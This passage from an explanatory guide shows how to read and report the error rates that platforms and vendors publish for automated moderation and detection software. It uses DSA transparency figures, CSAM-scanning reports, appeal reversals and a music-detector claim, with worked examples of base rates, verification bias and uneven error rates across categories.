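5. **Measure.** The filter flags 30 of the 300. The false positive rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%, so close-ups of sand are a real weak spot, though less than a third as bad as the first search suggested.

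## Published error rates and how to write about them

The school district could test its filter because it had the photographs and people to check them. Most readers have neither, so they depend on the figures operators publish. An operator can see all of its traffic, which outside auditors can't, but it also decides what counts as an error, which items to check and how to break down the results.

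### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of accuracy, and a possible rate of error, for their automated moderation. Very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template for platforms' transparency reports. Very large platforms first had to use it for reports covering the second half of 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026.

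The template asks for accuracy, precision and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the software catches). Platforms may add a false positive rate in a text field. They must report each type of moderation system separately, but separate figures for images, video and text are optional. The template sorts users' complaints about illegal content by subject but doesn't do the same for accuracy, so readers can't tell how often a platform's software gets a particular subject wrong. The language breakdown doesn't help with a nudity filter, because it leaves out items that break the rules only through their images.

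### Eight platforms and three percentages

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight social media platforms. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. (Elsewhere the paper describes LinkedIn's figures as being by country too.)

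The overall figures look comparable, but a calculation suggests that they aren't. If b is the share of tested items that broke the rules, then misses and false positives together must add up to the share of items that the software got wrong. This gives:

b = (1 − accuracy) / ((1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The ranges allow for rounding.

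| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% | 75% |
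| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 95–98% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |

Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on ordinary posts, few of which break any rule. TikTok's are consistent with a test on posts that nearly all broke a rule, perhaps because the software had already flagged them. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% would put accuracy at about 88% or higher, whatever share of the items broke the rules, and the published accuracy is lower than that.

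Facebook would rank first by accuracy, although its software missed almost half of the content it was meant to detect. A program that never flagged anything would match YouTube's 98.92% accuracy. Of a million items like those tested, about 10,800 would break the rules, and YouTube's software would catch about 16 of them. The violations it missed didn't necessarily stay online, because people or other tools may have caught them.

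It is also unclear which decisions the figures cover. Platforms must send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

### Several error rates from one company

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two error rates for the same mistakes. Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and about one in ten of its removals was wrong. The second figure comes from what Meta calls "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, which was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

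The first figure is close to a false positive rate, because Meta removed less than 1% of all posts and most of the rest were presumably harmless. It still allows up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts, and users made hundreds of billions. The figure can also stay low when the error rate for a small category is high. If one post in a thousand shows breastfeeding, for example, Meta could wrongly remove every one without the overall figure going above 0.1%. The announcement gives no error rates by subject or language.

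Meta's precision under the EU template, 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, is higher than these worldwide figures imply. Both sets of figures can be right, because the EU figures cover only automated moderation in the EU, while the worldwide figures cover all removals. An average over time can also hide a short rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rate of mistakes in the following quarter as steady, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

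TikTok (2025) announced an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for the first half of 2025, but its accuracy for the second half, under the new template, was 91.8%. A new definition is a more likely explanation for the drop than a real increase in errors, though a journalist who compared the two figures could report that errors had increased tenfold in six months. According to the trade news site Shopifreaks (2026), TikTok took down about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If its precision was still 97.6%, the more flattering of its template figures, about 2.3 million of those automated removals were wrong.

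### Scanning for child abuse material

A 2021 EU regulation let email and messaging providers scan for child sexual abuse material if they reported their errors every year. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) gathers the results from five companies. The companies did not use the official form, and they calculated their error rates in different ways.

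| Company | 2023 | 2024 | How it calculated the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm / all flagged items |
| Meta | 0.32% (about 11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored after appeal / all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account restrictions reversed / appeals |
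| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action / all such cases |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, according to the company |

Meta's lower rate is not directly comparable to Google's, because Google's reviewers checked what the software had flagged, while Meta counted only mistakes that users appealed. Users appealed about 254,500 of Meta's decisions in 2023 and 76,900 in 2024. With LinkedIn's formula, which divides by appeals, Meta's rates would have been 4.6% and 2.3%. LinkedIn's own 0% is not a valid result, because it comes from dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

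Yubo, a social app for young people, had a much higher error rate than Google partly because its software had a harder task. Google's figures are for hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Yubo's are for software that looks for new illegal images and for adults who groom children in chats. If a company used both methods and published one combined rate, that rate would depend mostly on how much it used each. Yubo also describes its 13% error rate as an "accuracy rate" of 87%, but the share of flags that reviewers confirm is called precision.

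All these rates leave out the harmless items that the software scanned and correctly ignored, so none of them is a false positive rate. The European Commission does give one in its conclusions, as low as 1 in 50 billion for some tools. At that rate, we would expect less than one false positive among the 21 billion items that Microsoft processed in 2023 and 2024, yet the company reversed its decisions on 34. The Commission's rate probably describes how often the software confuses two different pictures, whereas reversals could also come from harmless pictures that somebody mistakenly put on the list of illegal ones.

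### When only some items get checked

Reversals on appeal are easy to count, but the reversal rate can be much higher or lower than the true error rate. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users appealed under the Digital Services Act. That figure covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions.

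Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 40% of the wrong removals and 10% of the correct ones, which makes 400 justified appeals and 900 unjustified ones. If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the platform reverses 31% of appealed decisions and 4% of all removals, but 10% of its removals were wrong.

Comparing categories this way is even riskier. Suppose 10% of removals are wrong for both food pictures and swimwear pictures. Food bloggers appeal 80% of the wrong removals because they may lose income, while teenagers appeal only 5% of the wrong swimwear removals because they are embarrassed. The platform will restore 8% of the removed food pictures and 0.5% of the removed swimwear pictures, so its software will seem to make far more mistakes on food.

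Medical researchers call this kind of distortion verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive screening test than after a negative one. A study that includes only patients who had biopsies therefore leaves out many of the cancers the test missed.

A platform that checks only flagged items can't count misses. Checking a few unflagged items helps, but only if the platform weights them correctly. Suppose a filter scans 10,000 photographs, 100 of them nudes. It misses 20 nudes and wrongly flags 495 harmless pictures. Reviewers check everything the filter flagged and a random tenth of the rest. In that tenth, they find 2 missed nudes and about 940 harmless pictures.

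| | True rate | Each checked item counted once | Each unflagged item counted ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 2.4% (2 / 82) | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 34% (495 / 1,435) | 5% |

The middle column greatly understates how many nudes the filter misses and greatly overstates how many harmless pictures it flags. The weighted false negative rate is correct on average but imprecise, because the reviewers could easily have found no missed nudes, or five.

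The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a 2019 report that Facebook commissioned from independent experts. The experts wanted Facebook to publish precision and recall, and wrote that reversal rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy." Facebook gave a noncommittal reply, and its parent company Meta first published its worldwide enforcement precision in 2025.

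### Harmless requests to AI services

AI developers also use classifiers to block dangerous requests, and these can block a student's ordinary biology question by mistake. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, describes classifiers that screen search queries and AI prompts for subjects such as self-harm and violence. Microsoft tracks their precision, recall, "under blocking and over blocking" but gives no values. This may be because it argues that Bing's search and AI features don't generally carry out "content moderation" as the law defines it. Microsoft does report 1,817 appeals about images and videos that users tried to generate, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of requests Bing blocked and the number of appeals that succeeded.

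A biology teacher still couldn't learn from a rate for all requests how often the classifier blocks harmless biology questions. If a chatbot's classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and one harmless request in 200 is about biology, it could be blocking up to 10% of harmless biology questions. Computer security students could have the same problem. To describe the effect on either group, the developer would have to publish the share of that group's harmless questions that the classifier blocks.

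### What a gap between categories can mean

Even when an operator publishes error rates by category, it can be hard to explain why they differ. The filter may have learned a shortcut or seen too few examples of one category. But that category may also be harder for anyone to judge, have a different base rate, or have less reliable labels.

A good filter can have unequal error rates because one category contains more ambiguous pictures, as with the portraits and beach scenes earlier. Pfohl and colleagues show that the rates can differ even when pictures with the same correct label look alike in both categories. Suppose the school district has 1,000 art coursework pictures and 1,000 holiday pictures. In both categories, 40% of nudes and 10% of harmless pictures are ambiguous, but nudes are much more common in the coursework.

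| | Art coursework | Holiday pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly nude | 300 | 30 |
| Ambiguous, actually nude | 200 | 20 |
| Ambiguous, actually harmless | 50 | 95 |
| Clearly harmless | 450 | 855 |

A filter that can't tell coursework from holiday pictures makes the fewest mistakes by flagging every ambiguous picture, because 60% of the ambiguous pictures are nudes. It makes 145 mistakes, all false positives, and its false positive rate is 10% in both categories. A filter that can tell them apart does better by flagging only the ambiguous coursework. It makes 70 mistakes, but its error rates differ between the categories. It wrongly flags 10% of harmless coursework and no harmless holiday pictures, and it misses 40% of the nudes in holiday pictures and none in coursework.

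A filter can often identify the category from the picture. Pfohl and colleagues note that when groups look different enough, the best possible model makes the same predictions as it would if it were given each item's group. Content categories usually look different, so a well-trained filter would tend to make the 70 unevenly spread mistakes rather than the 145 evenly spread ones. Whether that is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

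Some checks can narrow down the explanation. If several people independently relabel a sample from each category and often disagree about one category, its content is hard to judge or the rules are vague. If they agree with each other but not with the original labels, the original labels are probably wrong. Running a second filter on the same pictures also helps. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, one filter flagged 18.5% of a collection's pictures of women and another flagged 1.2%, which suggests that harmless pictures of women are not inherently hard to classify. This isn't conclusive, because the second filter may flag less of everything, including real nudity.

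These checks work only if the items are a fair sample. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if items from different groups were selected in different ways, comparing the groups' error rates may be invalid unless the tester makes explicit assumptions about the selection. Appeals from food bloggers and teenagers are an example. Until someone has ruled out the other explanations, it is safer to write that a filter "flags harmless beach pictures four times as often as portraits" than that it "is biased against beach pictures".

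### What to ask for

A writer who receives an error rate from a seller or operator should ask for:

- **The definition of an error.** The answer should name the two counts that the company divided, such as human tracks flagged and human tracks tested.
- **The corpus.** This includes where the items came from, who labelled them and whether anyone checked items that the software had not flagged.
- **The mix.** The company should give each category's share of the harmless items and, separately, of the items that the software should flag.
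- **The threshold and the software version.** Both error rates should come from the threshold that customers use.
- **Counts by category.** "3 of 60" is more useful than "5%", because readers can see how small the test was.
- **Intervals.** These should allow for batches of items from the same album, author or website.

Companies often supply only some of this. The writer can still publish the figure, as long as the sentence adds nothing to what the company supplied. It is better to describe what happened, such as "the filter flagged 45 of 900 harmless photographs", than to use the terms "error rate" and "accuracy". If a tester found no errors, "none of 300" is better than "0%", which sounds like a guarantee. If nobody checked any items, as with LinkedIn's zero appeals, there is no rate to report.

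### Three ways to report "0.08%"

*AI Music Detection*, a help page from ACRCloud, which sells music recognition software, gives a false positive rate of 0.08% for human-made tracks. The company measured this on its own test data with the threshold at 50%. The page gives separate accuracy figures for ten AI music generators, from 96.37% for Boomy to 99.97% for Lyria, but doesn't break down the false positive rate by genre. It advises customers not to use a result as the only basis for a legal or enforcement decision.

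The page doesn't give the number of tracks tested. A rate of 0.08% could come from one error in 1,250 tracks, with a 95% interval of 0.01% to 0.45%, or from 80 errors in 100,000, with an interval of 0.06% to 0.10%. The page doesn't describe the mix of tracks either, but the AI-generated share can be estimated from the other figures. A precision of 99.98% and a recall of 99.88% are consistent with a false positive rate of 0.08% only if roughly 80% of the test tracks were AI-generated. A record label that receives mostly human-made music should therefore expect lower precision.

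The table shows how a writer might report the claim with different amounts of evidence. The first row is for an imaginary advertisement with no explanation, the second uses what ACRCloud publishes, and the third uses invented counts.

| Evidence | A sentence that it supports |
|---|---|
| An advertisement that promises "0.08% error" | The company advertises an error rate of 0.08% but does not explain what it counted as an error. |
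| ACRCloud's help page | In ACRCloud's own tests, its detector labelled 0.08% of human-made tracks as AI-generated. The company does not give the number of tracks or a rate for each genre. |
| Counts by genre from a random sample of human-made tracks | The detector wrongly flagged 80 of 100,000 human-made tracks (0.08%). Among ambient tracks it flagged 12 of 400 (3%), so its rate for similar ambient music is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%. |

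Only the third version would help an ambient musician, whose risk in this example is almost 40 times the advertised rate. A writer who has only the evidence for the first or second version can't guess the error rate for ambient music, but can ask the company for the missing counts and report whether it provided them.
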